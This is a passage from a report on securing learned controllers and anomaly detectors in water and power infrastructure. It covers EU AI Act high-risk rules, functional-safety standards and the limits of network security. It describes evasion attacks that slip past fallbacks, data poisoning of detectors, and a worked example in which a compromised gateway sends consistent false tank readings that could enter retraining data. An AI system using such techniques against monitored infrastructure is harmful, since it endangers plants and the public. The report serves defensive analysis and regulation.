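The fallback has to be independent of whatever caused the problem. If an ordinary level controller takes over but reads the same biased sensor, it will hold the tank at the same wrong level. A fallback rule that relies on the model's residuals may never trigger during a well-designed evasion attack. An intruder might also trigger the fallback deliberately, perhaps because manual operation is slower or more expensive.

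Manual operation requires enough staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a utility has 40 pumping stations and four crews, and each crew needs half an hour to reach a station and take over. If all the stations lose their learned controllers at once, the last one is taken over after five hours. Any tank that can overflow or run dry sooner needs an automatic fallback. Staff also have to practise manual operation, since the agencies expect these skills to fade as people rely on AI.

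### Infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties for infrastructure apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment, changed both the dates and the definition. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties for infrastructure systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law apply from 2 August 2028. By that later date, the European Commission must also add requirements for high-risk AI to the separate law on machinery, which matters for factories.

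The amendment defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers property or people's health and safety. A component fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce such risks. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation, automation or quality control don't count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

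The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, give examples. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, lists three conditions for an infrastructure system to fall into this category: it must be a safety component, it must serve the management and operation of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. If a small water utility without that designation ran the same model on the same kind of tank, its system would fall outside the category.

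The next table shows how the European Commission sorted some of its examples in the draft.

| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a water pressure monitoring system | Yes | It is a safety component in drinking-water supply |
| Grid anomaly detector that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Grid anomaly detector whose results guide later improvements | No | It has no direct safety function |
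| Warnings of impending power outages | No | They are one precaution among several |
| Demand forecast for a grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Maintenance model for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems still work independently |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

The duties apply to some uses of grid anomaly detection but not others. This makes sense, since the same software can do more harm when people use it to decide on a shutdown than when they use it to plan next year's improvements. But a supplier's description of the intended purpose can then determine whether the duties apply.

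The draft's reasoning about outage warnings is less convincing. It notes that a false warning doesn't create an outage, but an attacker may want to suppress a true warning. A false warning could also lead an operator to switch loads unnecessarily. The draft also doesn't count a forecast of grid imbalances as a safety component, although it accepts that an error could affect grid stability. The later final text counts any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" as a safety component, without specifying how direct the danger must be.

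The act's recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes infrastructure safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned controller that runs the pumps is necessary, so it could arguably fall outside that description, even though its errors affect the equipment more directly than those of a pressure monitor. But the rule about dangerous failures suggests that such controllers are covered, so their suppliers would be unwise to assume that they are exempt.

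#### Accuracy and cybersecurity duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it. Security measures must address poisoned data, poisoned models and adversarial examples, among other threats.

A declared accuracy figure could satisfy the wording of a rule and still be of little use to an operator, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right most of the time. A useful declaration would state the number of false alarms per day and list which disturbances the detector caught and which it missed.

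The duty to remain robust is relevant to drift, a shift in the data a model receives. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that data can shift because of outside changes, such as new measuring equipment, or a feedback loop in which the model's outputs influence its later data. A detector has such a loop if engineers retrain it only on readings that raised no alarm.

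The amendment also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The system must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

These rules will not apply to many existing models for years. The act applies to a high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Operators who retrain a detector after the 2027 date will need to establish whether the new version counts as a significant change.

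### Functional-safety standards

Functional-safety standards cover equipment that has to work when something else fails. IEC 61508, the general standard, and IEC 61511, which applies to the process industries, sort safety functions into integrity levels. At level 2, for example, a function that is rarely needed must have less than a 1 in 100 chance of failing when it is needed.

Showing this for a learned model takes many tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

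1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 36 | 8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

SWaT contains 36 attacks, so a detector that caught every one could still miss up to 8% of similar attacks. Even 299 successful tests would support a claim about level 2 only if real events resembled the test cases. These limits don't apply to evasion, because an attacker looks for cases that the tests left out. Conventional safety equipment has an advantage here because its logic is short enough for engineers to inspect as well as test.

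Standards bodies have started to address AI directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. For plants, the second arrangement is the easiest to justify. For example, a learned controller can adjust a pump while a separate level switch with no learned parts stops the pump at a fixed limit, so only the switch needs a high safety integrity level.

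That document is a technical report, so it is informative and sets no requirements. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. According to BSI, the British standards body, its planned scope includes how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The joint guidance also notes that current AI standards are mainly suited to IT systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of OT.

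### Whether existing industrial security is enough

An engineer could argue that plants don't need special security rules for learned models, because a model is software and attackers need access before they can change its inputs. Existing standards such as IEC 62443 already call for dividing networks into zones and controlling the connections between them. In Monterrey, an ordinary login stopped the intruders. If they had got further, independent safety equipment could have limited the harm. CISA and its partners advise operators to integrate AI systems "the same as any new OT systems", by testing their effects on safety and checking their network connections.

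This argument is strong for outside intruders but weaker for false data that arrive over a permitted connection, such as one from a sensor gateway that a contractor maintains. The table compares how common controls work in the two cases.

| Control | Intruder at a login page | False readings from a permitted gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Can block the connection | Allows it, because the model needs the data |
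| Password | Can refuse access | Doesn't help once the gateway is connected |
| Authenticated readings | Reject messages sent without the key | Accept false values that the gateway itself signs |
| Range check | Doesn't apply | Rejects only extreme values |
| Safety equipment with its own sensor | Can limit physical harm | Can limit physical harm |

Suppose the gateway carries both the level and outflow readings for the tank. The true level rises from 2 metres by 10 mm a minute, but the gateway reports a steady level and an outflow equal to the inflow of 36. These readings pass every control on the data because both values are in the normal range, the messages carry valid authentication codes, and the readings satisfy the tank's balance. If the safety instrumented system has its own sensor, it closes the inlet when the level reaches 2.8 metres, after 80 minutes.

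The existing safety design keeps the tank from overflowing. But at one reading a second, the archive holds 4,800 false records that raised no alarm. The contamination tests on SWaT showed that even a small share of attack records in the training data can badly degrade some detectors. Staff can remove the false records if they find out why the safety system acted, but if they blame a faulty valve, the next version of the detector may learn to treat those records as normal.

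False readings would also mislead a conventional controller, so much of this weakness existed before machine learning. Learned models add another route for attack through their training data, and their responses are harder to predict when many channels feed into one output. Existing security and safety practice may be enough for a model that only gives advice, learns from reviewed data and works alongside independent protection. A model that retrains itself or sends commands also needs tests with consistent false data, a record of where its training data came from, and limits on its output that it can't change.
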